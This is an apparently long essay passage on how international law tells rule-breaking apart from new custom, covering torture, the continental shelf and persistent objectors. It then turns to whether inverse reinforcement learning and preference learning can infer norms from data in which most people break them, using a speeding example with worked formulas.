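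Governments rarely defend torture as such. They deny it, hide it or call it something else. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawyers in the US Department of Justice secretly advised that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. The CIA subjected prisoners to waterboarding, and in 2005 President George W. Bush told reporters, "We do not torture." The lawyers went well beyond narrowing the definition and also argued that necessity or the president's wartime powers might excuse interrogators, but the government did not tell other states that it had a right to torture.

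An American court had considered the same pattern of denial in *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980). In 1976, Joelito Filártiga, the 17-year-old son of a doctor who opposed Paraguay's dictatorship, died under torture in Asunción. His family blamed a police inspector, Américo Peña-Irala, and later found him living in Brooklyn. They sued him under a 1789 statute that lets foreigners bring claims in federal courts for wrongs that violate the law of nations, so the court had to decide whether the law of nations forbids a state to torture its own citizens.

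The judges held that torture by government officials violates international law. They relied on UN declarations, human rights treaties and the constitutions of more than 55 countries. They also cited the State Department's experience that no government accused of torture had asserted a right to torture its nationals. Most denied the accusation, and a few said that the acts were unauthorized or amounted only to rough treatment. The court added in a footnote that frequent violation did not make the prohibition any less binding.

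The International Court of Justice reached the same result in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, whom survivors accused of mass torture. The Court said that the prohibition of torture was part of customary law, based on widespread practice and acceptance as law. It cited international instruments, the domestic law of almost all states, and the regular denunciation of torture in national and international bodies. These remarks were made in passing, since Belgium's successful claim rested on the Convention against Torture. The Court did not weigh the contrary conduct, so Petersen's objection still applies to the judgment, although the evidence in *Filártiga* partly addresses it.

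Secrecy also keeps torture from counting as state practice in law, because only conduct that other states know of counts. A prison cannot help establish a practice of permitted torture while it stays secret. When journalists or survivors expose it, protests and denials usually follow, so by the time the conduct can count, there is also evidence of how states regard it.

### Departures that made new law

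Customs sometimes change because states stop following them. The International Court of Justice explained in the *Nicaragua* case that if a state relies on a new right, or on an exception nobody has claimed before, and other states share that position in principle, the law may begin to shift.

The judges found no such claim. American officials had given reasons for intervening in other countries, such as those countries' domestic policies, ideology and level of armaments. The Court classed these as statements of policy because the United States had not said that the law allowed intervention on those grounds. Nicaragua had expressed sympathy for the opposition in El Salvador but had not argued that this gave it a legal right to intervene. The Court added that it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward. Two governments could therefore each back rebels abroad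 without either supporting a right to do so.

Brian Lepard, in his chapter of Bradley's *Custom's Future* (2016), explains that when a state is the first to claim a new right, others will initially label its conduct a violation, though it might be an experiment with a better rule. He also cites the legal scholar Karol Wolfke, who held that ending an old and settled custom takes more practice, and more uniform practice, than creating a new one. Johnston (2024) argues that lawyers should apply the same two-element test to a later custom as to the first. The two positions are compatible. Even if the test stays the same, the evidence becomes harder to interpret, because every departure from an established rule might be a simple breach or the start of a new rule.

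A successful claim shaped the law of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from a coast. In September 1945 President Harry Truman proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of the shelf off its coasts as its own, even where the shelf lay under the high seas. Oil companies were becoming able to drill there. Truman called the claim reasonable and just, and described the shelf as an extension of the land. He also said the waters above would remain high seas, open to navigation.

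Other coastal states soon made their own claims, and few governments objected to the American one. By 1958 states had written coastal rights over the shelf into a treaty, and in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969) the International Court of Justice treated Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. Lepard cites the shelf as a custom that developed quickly, but the change was not instant. In 1951 Lord Asquith, arbitrating whether an oil concession in Abu Dhabi covered the seabed, concluded that the doctrine was not yet an established rule.

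Several Latin American governments went further. In 1947, Chile and Peru claimed the sea itself out to 200 miles, and the United States and Britain protested. These claims were as open as Truman's, but for decades they did not become general law. States eventually negotiated a compromise, the exclusive economic zone, in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources out to 200 miles while foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation. By 1985 the Court had accepted that the zone was part of customary law. The protests delayed the change and probably shaped it, but did not prevent it.

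The shelf is an imperfect example of change through breach, because it is debatable whether Truman broke any settled rule. Few states had been able to exploit the deep seabed before. State immunity is a better example. In the nineteenth century, courts in many countries refused to hear any lawsuit against a foreign state. Belgian and Italian courts then began to allow suits over commercial dealings. The US State Department adopted this exception in 1952, and most states now accept it. If the old immunity was a binding custom, the first courts to depart from it were in breach. But they did so openly, and explained in published judgments why a state that engages in trade should be liable for its debts as a merchant would be.

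### Five signs

Torture and the shelf claims both departed from what states had previously done or declared. Five signs help explain why torture remained a breach while the shelf claims made law. Courts use each of these signs, but the selection is this report's own.

| Sign | Torture | Claims to the continental shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Open claim of right | Governments do not claim a right to torture | Truman and his successors in other states announced their claims publicly |
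| Excuse | Common: unauthorized officers, necessity, or treatment short of torture | Little need for one, since states said they were exercising a right |
| Concealment | Usual | None; a claim to the seabed works only if others know of it |
| Protest | Regular, but often muted toward allies | Little against claims to the shelf, more against claims to the waters above |
| Acquiescence | Some silence, but hardly any state accepts torture as lawful | Wide, and many coastal states made similar claims |

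A state can act openly without claiming a right to do so. In *Right of Passage* (1960), Portugal argued that custom entitled it to move troops across Indian territory to reach its enclaves. The Commission recounts that Portuguese forces had regularly crossed with permission, first from the British and then from India. The Court found that the need for permission contradicted any claim to cross as of right, even if permission had always been granted. A record of the crossings alone would not show that permission was needed.

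Acquiescence can establish a right that nobody announced. People living on the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, had long fished there to feed their families. Official records of this were unlikely in such a remote area. When the International Court of Justice decided the dispute in 2009, it gave particular weight to Nicaragua's failure to deny the right over a very long period. This silence was informative because Nicaragua had had every opportunity to object.

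Concealment and protest can be misleading evidence of a binding rule. States have spied on one another for centuries. They hide it and deny it when caught, and the victims expel diplomats. Yet lawyers disagree about whether any general custom forbids peacetime espionage. Spies would work in secret even if everyone agreed that spying was lawful, because an exposed spy learns little. Torture doesn't depend on secrecy in the same way, and a regime that wants to frighten its opponents might even prefer them to know about it. So when a government hides its torture chambers, it is more likely trying to avoid condemnation. For each activity, an investigator has to ask what the conduct would look like if no rule existed.

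A state's interests also affect whether it protests. A small state that depends on a larger one for aid may keep quiet about violations it considers unlawful, and a rival may protest loudly about conduct it engages in itself. Protests from states with nothing to gain, or against their own allies, are therefore better evidence of what states hold binding. Similarly, a resident who complains about her neighbor's speeding may be motivated by a quarrel over a fence, but she has less reason to invent a complaint about her brother's speeding.

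### States that object from the start

International lawyers distinguish a state that breaks an accepted rule from a "persistent objector", a state that rejected the rule while it was forming. According to the Commission, the rule does not apply to a persistent objector as long as it keeps up its objection. The state must object clearly, let other states know, and repeat the objection whenever silence might suggest that it had given in. Once its position is well known, it need not respond on every occasion.

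The Commission gives the example of the territorial sea, the belt of water in which a coastal state is sovereign. While a maximum of 12 miles was becoming the rule, some states still favored three, four or six. They could try to stop the new rule from forming or, failing that, refuse to have wider claims enforced against them. If enough states object, no general rule emerges.

A state cannot begin objecting after the rule has formed. *Withdrawing from International Custom*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, quotes an expert committee's view that the exemption for objectors does not help states that came into existence after a rule had matured, as many former colonies did. The exemption, where it exists, also covers only the objector. A government's consistent, open rejection of a rule shows that government's own position, and other states may still hold the rule binding among themselves.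 Whether any state can opt out of rules of the highest rank, such as the prohibition of torture, is a separate question.

### Can hypocrisy make law?

The reasoning in *Nicaragua* gives great weight to what governments say. A dictator can vote for a resolution against torture while sending prisoners to be tortured. If lawyers count his vote as acceptance of the rule and his conduct as a mere breach, governments seem able to make law through hypocrisy, and more easily than through honest behavior. The American legal scholar Anthony D'Amato attacked the judgment on similar grounds in *Trashing Customary International Law* (1987), complaining that the Court had started from declared rules and paid too little attention to what states did.

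The judgment partly supports him. The Court insisted that practice must confirm what states say they accept. But it said that "established and substantial practice" backed the ban on intervention without listing any examples at that point, and it devoted far more space to resolutions and conference declarations.

One reply is that official statements have more consequences than they seem to. In 1965 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration against intervention, but told the Assembly's committee that the text was only a statement of political intention. It made no similar remark about the 1970 declaration, which repeated the main points and called its principles basic principles of international law. The Court relied on this difference. Governments employ lawyers to insert such qualifications because they know that others may later hold them to what they accepted. This care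 suggests that making an unqualified statement carries some risk, though presumably little for a government that expects nobody to enforce it.

Investigators can also test an official excuse against other conduct. The UN Charter requires a state that uses force in self-defense to report it immediately to the Security Council. The Court held that customary law contains no such requirement, but that a missing report could help show whether the state believed it was defending itself. Similarly, a police chief who says that a beating was unauthorized is more credible if he prosecutes the officers.

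A second reply accepts that the dictator is lying. He denies torture because he expects his audience to condemn it, so his denial is weak evidence about what he thinks but better evidence about what others hold binding. This fits Hart's account, on which acceptance of a rule does not require moral conviction. But if every government condemns torture only because it expects the others to, each may overestimate how much the rest care. The shared expectation might sustain the rule for years, but it could collapse quickly once a few powerful states openly said that they did not accept the rule.

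In *Custom on a Sliding Scale* (1987), Frederic Kirgis proposed instead that practice and acceptance can partly compensate for each other. Where states behave very consistently, a court needs little separate proof that they accept a rule. As practice becomes less consistent, the court needs stronger proof of acceptance, and clear acceptance may be enough even with hardly any practice. Kirgis thought courts would more readily let acceptance make up for weak practice where the conduct was destabilizing or morally distasteful, as with aggression or violations of basic human rights. On this view, because states' record on torture is weak, courts need unusually strong evidence that states accept the prohibition, and such evidence exists.

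The scale describes fairly well what courts do, but both ends cause problems. At one end, red carpets for visiting presidents could count as law unless someone showed that governments regard them as a courtesy. At the other, a resolution that nobody obeys could create a binding rule. The Commission accepts neither result, and says that states and courts have not adopted theories that drop one of the two elements. Kirgis also makes the amount of evidence required depend partly on how bad the conduct is. That may be a sensible way to decide what the law should prohibit, but the badness of torture doesn't show that governments accept a prohibition.

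Anthea Roberts tried to reconcile two ways of finding custom in *Traditional and Modern Approaches to Customary International Law* (2001). In her account, the traditional approach infers a rule from many instances of conduct. The modern approach starts from general statements, such as resolutions and widely accepted treaties, and can produce custom much faster. *Nicaragua* is a leading example of the modern approach. Traditional custom stays close to what states do but may give legal force to bad practices, while modern custom can express shared ideals but may not reflect how states actually behave.

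Roberts asks an interpreter to find the possible rules that adequately fit both conduct and statements, and then to choose among them partly on moral and political grounds. This gives an open role to the moral judgment that Kirgis builds into his scale. A prohibition of torture, for example, fits the evidence from treaties, national laws, denials and condemnations, and the moral case settles any remaining doubt. Someone who only wants to know what states hold binding can use the first step, but the second is risky because an investigator who lets a rule's merits fill gaps in the evidence will tend to conclude that people already accept what he or she thinks is right.

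Bruno Simma and Philip Alston argued in 1992 that human rights fit better under the general principles of law than under custom. Article 38 lists the two separately. A lawyer could then treat torture as unlawful without having to claim that governments generally refrain from it. The proposal is attractive because it lets lawyers acknowledge how governments behave, but it still relies on official declarations to show that states recognize the principle.

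### How much disobedience can a rule survive?

No court has said what percentage of conduct must comply with a rule, but paragraph 186 requires conduct to be generally consistent with the rule. The Commission finds no general practice where acts diverge so much that no pattern is visible. Excuses and protests can explain departures from a pattern only if the conduct itself shows one.

Submarine warfare came close to testing whether widespread violations can undo a rule. In a 1936 agreement, states confirmed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship without first bringing the people on board to safety, subject to narrow exceptions. During the Second World War, German submarines sank ships without warning, the British Admiralty ordered its submarines to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, and the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day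 in the war. The rule survived at Nuremberg, where the tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the rules on submarine warfare. But because of the British and American conduct, the tribunal did not base his sentence on those violations.

A rule is in serious doubt when most people with occasion to follow it no longer do, and their departures no longer bring excuses, protests or other sanctions. The doubt is greater if people openly claim a right to act otherwise. If compliance has collapsed but violators still apologize and others still object, the evidence is mixed. The custom might survive on Kirgis's scale, but not on a strict reading of the two-element test, which requires a general practice. Even if the custom fails that test, people may still hold the standard binding.

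The road with the 30 mph limit falls into this last group. Because 80% of drivers exceed 30, their conduct is not in general consistent with the limit, so the limit would not qualify as a custom under paragraph 186. It is law because an authority enacted it. A machine that cannot read the signs could still find that drivers slow down and apologize when a resident waves at them, make excuses to passengers who have no power to fine them, and never claim a right to drive at 36. That would be good evidence that drivers hold a lower limit binding, though it would not by itself show that the limit is 30.

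## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer when most people break a rule?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would best explain observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behavior that earns a high score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. On the road where 80% of drivers exceed 30 mph, a machine using a standard version of this method infers that drivers value speeding more than obeying the limit. If it then maximizes the inferred reward, it speeds on every trip.

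### From behavior to reward

A researcher first describes the task as a set of states and actions. A state is a situation, such as a car's position and speed, and an action is something the driver can do in that state, such as accelerate. A path is a sequence of states and actions, such as a whole trip, and its reward is the sum of the scores that the reward function gives each state and action in it.

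Many reward functions explain the same behavior. If every action earns zero reward, every way of driving is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. They suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible. But people make mistakes, and sometimes no sensible reward function makes everything they did optimal.

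Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for imperfect behavior by assuming that people choose better paths more often, but not always. Where actions have predictable results, their formula is:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

R(path) is the path's total reward. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available paths, and makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The machine looks for the reward function that gives the recorded paths the highest probability. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which picks, from all probability distributions that match the demonstrations on average, the one that adds no further preferences.

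Many researchers multiply the reward by a number β, which measures how reliably people pick the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that choices are completely random when β is zero and approach perfect optimality as β grows. This version is called Boltzmann rationality.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using location data from over 100,000 miles of driving. They fitted the reward function to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted routes for the rest. On average, the predicted route matched 79% of the distance the driver actually took, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The reward function's 22 features covered the type of road, its speed category, its number of lanes and the turns between roads. None measured the taxi's speed, so the result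 is evidence that the method can recover which roads drivers prefer, but it doesn't show whether they obeyed speed limits.

The main alternative is imitation, or behavioral cloning, which copies the recorded actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list reasons to prefer a reward function: the machine may have to outperform people, work in new environments or be easy to interpret. For example, someone who has only copied drivers in a town without roundabouts won't know what to do at one, but could work it out if they knew that drivers want to arrive soon and avoid collisions.

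### The reward for speeding

Suppose that drivers on the road have two options, 30 mph and 36 mph. Under the exponential formula, with β set to 1, the probability of speeding depends only on d, the reward for driving at 36 minus the reward for driving at 30:

P(speeding) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

If 80% of drivers speed, d is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The machine infers that speeding is worth 1.39 units more than obeying.

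The machine's behavior depends on how it uses this number. If it picks actions at random according to the same formula, it speeds on 80% of trips, as the drivers do. But engineers usually infer a reward function so that a machine can maximize it, and driving at 36 always scores 1.39 more. The machine therefore speeds on every trip, and the drivers who obey have no influence on what it does. The size of the majority makes no difference. If 51% of drivers sped, the machine would still speed every time, even though the advantage of speeding would be only 0.04, and if 49% did, it would never speed.

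The machines' own driving could also end up in the data. If these machines made up a quarter of the traffic and everyone else drove as before, 85% of the cars in the next recording would be speeding.

Changing β doesn't help. If β is 2, the advantage of speeding falls to 0.69, but speeding still has the higher reward. With two options, the formula always gives a higher reward to whichever one people choose more often, so it can treat only the 20% who obey as making a mistake. A machine that relies on it therefore can't infer, whatever the data, that most drivers are doing something they think they shouldn't.

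### A gain minus a norm cost

The machine could avoid this conclusion if it split the reward into two parts. Speeding brings a gain, mainly the time saved, and may also carry a norm penalty, the reward a driver loses by breaking a limit she holds binding. The machine can infer only the gain minus the penalty from the speeds on the road. A gain of 1.39 with no norm penalty fits those speeds exactly as well as a gain of 5 with a norm penalty of 3.61, and recording another million cars on the same road would not show which is right.

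Observing drivers on a different road might show whether they have a norm cost. Suppose a second road, with the same limit, ends at a railroad crossing where everyone has to wait anyway, so speeding gains nothing. Drivers with no norm cost would be indifferent, and the formula predicts that 50% of them would speed. With a norm cost of 3.61, it predicts 2.6%. If ten drivers in a row kept to 30, the likelihood ratio would be nearly 800 to one in favor of the norm cost.

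That is impressive for ten cars, but it depends on the gain being exactly zero. Drivers who like to save fuel might also keep to 30 at the crossing without holding any limit binding. Lawyers are wary of convenient conduct for the same reason. Ziebart and colleagues don't discuss law, but their formula also supports the lawyers' preference for conduct that involves a sacrifice. Suppose the machine learns from what drivers pay on toll roads that the time saved by speeding on the first road is worth 5 units. Without a norm cost, only 0.7% of drivers would obey the limit there, but 20% do. A driver is about 30 times as likely to give up that gain and obey with a norm cost of 3.61 as with none. The machine can infer this only because it learned the size of the gain separately, from the toll roads.

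The 80% figure may also combine two kinds of drivers. Perhaps four in five don't hold the limit binding and always speed on the first road, while one in five holds it binding and never speeds. At the railroad crossing, 40% of all drivers would then speed. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one reward function to all their taxi drivers, which is reasonable for predicting routes, but a single function cannot represent a population that disagrees about a rule. To detect the disagreement, the machine would have to recognize the same cars on many trips.

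### Obligation or fear of a fine?

Even if the machine establishes that speeding lowers drivers' reward by 3.61 units, that figure doesn't show why. The reduction could come from a sense of obligation, but it could also come from the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, or from embarrassment in front of the neighbors.

The machine could observe drivers when there is no chance of a fine, for example while the only speed camera is visibly out of order. Speeding still gains 5 units. If drivers had been held back only by fear of the fine, 99.3% should now speed. If they had been held back only by obligation, the figure should stay at 80%, and if both had mattered equally, it should be about 96%. The test is imperfect because drivers may suspect a hidden patrol, and some may think a broken camera means the council has given up on the limit. It also can't separate obligation from fear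 of the neighbors, who can still see the cars.

Some researchers build agents that have no sense of obligation. *NormGym* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, places an AI system in a simulated community with a hidden norm. The system's reward is its task score minus a fixed penalty for each sanction it receives. This suits the test, because Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behavior, backed by observable sanctions. But an observer who inferred the system's reward function perfectly would find only a task and a penalty for sanctions. Some models of human behavior give the norm a variable of its own, separate from what people want, so a machine using them can at least try to infer whether people hold the norm binding.

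### Behavior alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

All these calculations assume that people choose better options exponentially more often. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine can infer if it doesn't know how rational people are. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her behavior.

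A one-line proof shows that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always some planner that would produce that behavior from that reward function. Consider a driver who always goes at 36 mph. She may want to go at 36 and be good at getting what she wants. She may want nothing in particular and go at 36 out of habit. Or she may hate going at 36 but always pick the option she likes least.

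More observations would not rule any of these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The road that ends at a railroad crossing helped earlier only because both explanations used the same planner, the formula that connects rewards with choices, and no road can help if the planner is unknown too.

A machine cannot rule out the perverse driver by preferring simpler explanations, even though the perverse driver seems far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the sensible driver into the perverse one just by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, so the two programs are about equally long. A machine therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's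 values from their exact opposite.

The explanation by blind routine is worse still, because it contains little more than a description of the behavior and so is close to the shortest possible program. A realistic account must include a lot about human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, although they present this step as a conjecture. Their results also require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

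Whatever a machine does based on its guess about the reward function, some reward function that fits the behavior would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### What extra assumptions buy

People nevertheless judge all the time what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and say a machine needs some too.

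Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption. It gives a definite answer for the speeding drivers but treats every departure from the best option as random noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's departures are systematic. An engineer could instead assume that drivers are impatient and overrate the time they save. Suppose the time is really worth 2 units to them, impatience makes it feel like 5, and the norm cost is 3.61. Drivers still speed 80% of the time. But without the impatience, speeding is worth 1.61 units less than obeying, and a machine that maximizes the corrected reward never speeds. So two engineers with the same recording but different assumptions about drivers can build machines that drive in opposite ways.

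In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) look for a middle ground between assuming perfect rationality and assuming nothing. A researcher using their framework fixes some features of the decision-maker in advance and infers the others from behavior. This makes the assumptions explicit but doesn't show which ones are right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a researcher who lists known biases may miss an important one.

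Lawyers make assumptions of this kind when they look for acceptance as law. They presume that a foreign minister who says the law requires something is expressing the state's conviction, and that a government that makes excuses accepts the rule it broke. Speaking is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it. A sufficiently perverse planner could make people apologize even if they hold nothing binding. Treating speech as evidence of a sense of obligation therefore still requires assuming that people's excuses and complaints usually have something to do with what they accept. This assumption is fairly modest, and most people would grant it more readily than the claim that drivers most value whatever they do most often.

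### Inferring prohibitions from what people avoid

A machine that already has a rough model of what drivers want can look for attractive options that no driver takes, and infer that something forbids them. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) developed this idea, now called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, a general model of cars might include speeds of up to 500 kilometers per hour, but drivers on a particular road never exceed 100 because of a speed limit.

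The method uses Ziebart and colleagues' formula with one change. Paths that violate a constraint have a probability of zero, which makes the remaining paths more probable. The machine looks for the constraint that removes as many otherwise likely paths as possible without removing any that someone took. It repeats the search, adding one constraint at a time, until another would improve the fit too little.

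This inference works very well when everybody complies. Suppose 80% of drivers would exceed 30 mph if no rule stopped them. Each driver who keeps to 30 then multiplies the likelihood of a 30 mph limit by five, and ten such drivers multiply it by nearly ten million.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on simulated agents crossing a grid and on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. From the volunteers' paths, the method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor, though it also marked three clear squares as blocked. On the grid, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because no agent heading for the goal had any reason to move that way. Lawyers similarly refuse to infer a rule against seizing fishing boats from the fact that a landlocked country never seizes them.

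Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviors that are either infeasible or prohibited. In their example, a car never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine is too weak, and the machine learns this limit the same way it learns the speed limit. The method can therefore show that drivers stay below some speed, but not whether the reason is a rule, a weak engine or a pothole. France's argument in the *Lotus* case similarly failed because states might have had reasons other than duty for not prosecuting.

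The method fails on the road where 80% of drivers speed. A single car at 36 mph gives a 30 mph limit zero probability, however many others obey it. If the fastest of a thousand cars went at 58, the lowest limit the machine can infer is 58, and further observations can only raise that figure. International lawyers can keep a rule despite violations because they can classify them as breaches, but Scobee and Sastry's formula has no such category. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the machine can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. Removing the speeders from the data first would solve the problem, but that requires already knowing the limit.

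*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to complicated tasks by training a neural network to estimate which actions are allowed. In its main example, an expert takes a long route over a bridge because a lion is sitting on the shorter one, and a machine given no information about the lion learns to avoid the shorter route too. The network's output can lie anywhere between "forbidden" and "allowed", so one violation no longer rules out a constraint entirely. But the method still learns from an agent that abides by the constraints. The paper describes human drivers as trying to save time while taking care not to break traffic rules, but many British drivers are less careful than that.

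Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states it when describing the basic method. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also starts from demonstrations of people or machines performing a task safely.

Even demonstrators who always follow a rule may not reveal it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues, with a proof and experiments, that the method recovers a larger set of situations than the violations themselves, because it includes every situation from which a violation has become unavoidable. If the rule is "do not hit the school gate", careful drivers also avoid going at 60 just in front of it, because they could not stop in time, and the machine learns to avoid that too. This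 is useful for safety, but a truck needs more room to stop than a small car, so the machine would infer different constraints from truck and car drivers who follow the same rule.

### Learning from flawed demonstrators

Several recent methods drop the assumption that everyone complies. The mildest change is to allow for noise. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, replace strict constraints with penalties, so a demonstration may slightly exceed a limit without ruling that limit out. In simulations of three systems with noisy demonstrations, this outperformed older ways of relaxing constraints. It should help with a driver who means to do 30 and drifts up to 31. Drivers who deliberately do 36 are a different problem, because their deviations are all in the same direction and don't average out.

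Another approach is to show the machine examples of what not to do. In *SafeMIL* (2025), Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran label whole trips as undesirable, and the machine has to work out which moments made them so. In *OSIL* (2026), the same researchers give the machine a large collection of successful demonstrations that violate safety limits to varying degrees, and a small set that someone has marked as clearly unsafe. For driving, they suggest the marked set could include people running red lights.

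The machine learns a cost for each action so that the marked demonstrations usually have a higher total cost than the unmarked ones. It then imitates the large collection as closely as it can while keeping its own expected cost below a threshold. Burnwal and colleagues report that, across simulated tasks involving speed limits and navigation, OSIL's policies were safer than those of the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8 and still did well at the task.

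OSIL learns that running a red light is wrong because someone marks it as wrong, much as a sanction would, and it generalizes from those marks. It also relies on unmarked demonstrations being safer on average than marked ones. If the police marked only the drivers who go at 60 on the road with the 30 mph limit, the machine could learn to avoid 60 but still imitate the drivers who go at 36.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use hardly any labels in *Imitating the Imperfect*. They assume that each demonstrator mixes good and bad actions in unknown proportions, which differ between demonstrators. The machine first learns to guess which demonstrator produced each action. Actions that come disproportionately from the same few demonstrators probably belong together, so the machine can sort all the actions into two groups and estimate how much each demonstrator contributed to each group. It then practices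 the task and gets a higher reward for actions that resemble the good group.

In the hardest test, the machine had to control simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, and it earned points for doing it well. Each of six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 actions, of which only 5% to 15% were good.

| Simulated body | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues | Standard method given only the good actions |
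|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,473 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

A machine can thus learn to perform well from demonstrators who nearly always perform badly. But Pan and colleagues made the problem somewhat easier by building the bad actions from a single weaker policy that all six demonstrators shared, and by setting the proportion of actions that the machine should treat as good to the true average in the practice stage. Nobody could supply that proportion for a real road without already knowing how many drivers were breaking the rule.

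The method also cannot determine by itself which group is good. The same data fits equally well if demonstrators act well 10% of the time or, with the labels swapped, 90% of the time. This is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward function. Pan and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by asking an expert to check five of the machine's labels, and found that a single check worked about as well.

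On the road, the machine might sort the cars into those that go at 30 and those that go at 36, if some drivers speed more often than others. It would then need one answer from an expert, and the result would depend entirely on the question asked. An expert may choose 36 when asked which is better driving, because it keeps up with the traffic, but 30 when asked which speed drivers here think they are obliged to keep.

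## Does learning from stated preferences avoid the problem?

In preference learning, engineers ask many people to compare or rate options, then fit a reward function to the answers. This avoids part of the problem, because people can condemn things they do themselves. But raters may answer according to what they like, what they expect or what they think the rules require, and a single reward function cannot distinguish these kinds of answers.

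### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula bears the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a rater picks option A over option B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. This is the exponential formula from inverse reinforcement learning applied to two options, except that the choice is now an answer to a question rather than an act on the road.

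Suppose raters compare pairs of clips of cars on the road with the 30 mph limit. Three in four prefer a car at 30 to one at 36, and three in four prefer a car at 36 to one at 45. Odds of three to one correspond to a reward difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, so the machine could give 45 mph a reward of 0, 36 a reward of 1.10 and 30 a reward of 2.20. The formula then predicts that 90% of raters would prefer 30 to 45, although nobody compared those two clips.

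Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same formula to train chatbots and other AI systems. The system produces two answers to a request and a person picks the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer, so that the formula gives the recorded choices the highest probability. Finally, they train the system to produce answers that score highly. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), the developers of systems like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine human feedback with feedback from AI models. Both the people and the AI models judge the system's outputs against specifications that the developers typically write themselves.

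### What ratings add

A driver who speeds every day can still say that speeding is wrong. A machine using the standard formula can't learn that from her driving alone. Suppose 80% of drivers go at 36, but when asked which of two drivers is behaving properly, 80% pick the one going at 30. The machine infers from their driving that speeding is worth 1.39 units more than obeying, but infers from their answers that it is worth 1.39 units less.

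Raters can also judge conduct that nobody engages in. The judges in the *Lotus* case couldn't tell why states had abstained, but a questioner can ask people why they abstain. Pedestrians can answer questions about speeding even though a record of cars doesn't include them.

### Three answers in one score

"I like this better", "most people would do this" and "this is required" are different answers, and one person can give all three about the same pair of clips. Imagine 100 raters who compare a car at 30 with a car at 36:

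| Question | Raters who pick the car at 36 | Reward for 36 minus reward for 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Which car would you rather be in? | 70% | 0.85 |
| Which speed would most drivers choose? | 95% | 2.94 |
| Which driver is doing what drivers here are required to do? | 15% | −1.73 |
| All three, pooled | 60% | 0.41 |

A machine that maximizes the pooled reward drives at 36, although 85% of the raters think the rules require otherwise. Engineers are unlikely to pool these questions on purpose, but raters who see only "Which is better?" will interpret it in different ways.

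Real surveys are usually more specific. Researchers have asked raters how well a robot achieved its goal, or how well a chatbot's answer followed instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A getaway driver can be very good at his job even though he shouldn't be doing it. They also imagine a survey that asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but we still wouldn't know whether they think the model should do it.

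Even if every rater has obligation in mind, comparisons don't reveal the line between allowed and forbidden. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change its result. In the example with three speeds, raters might make the same choices whether they held a limit of 30, 40 or 50 binding, since they could regard slower driving as safer. To find the line, someone has to ask separately whether each speed is allowed.

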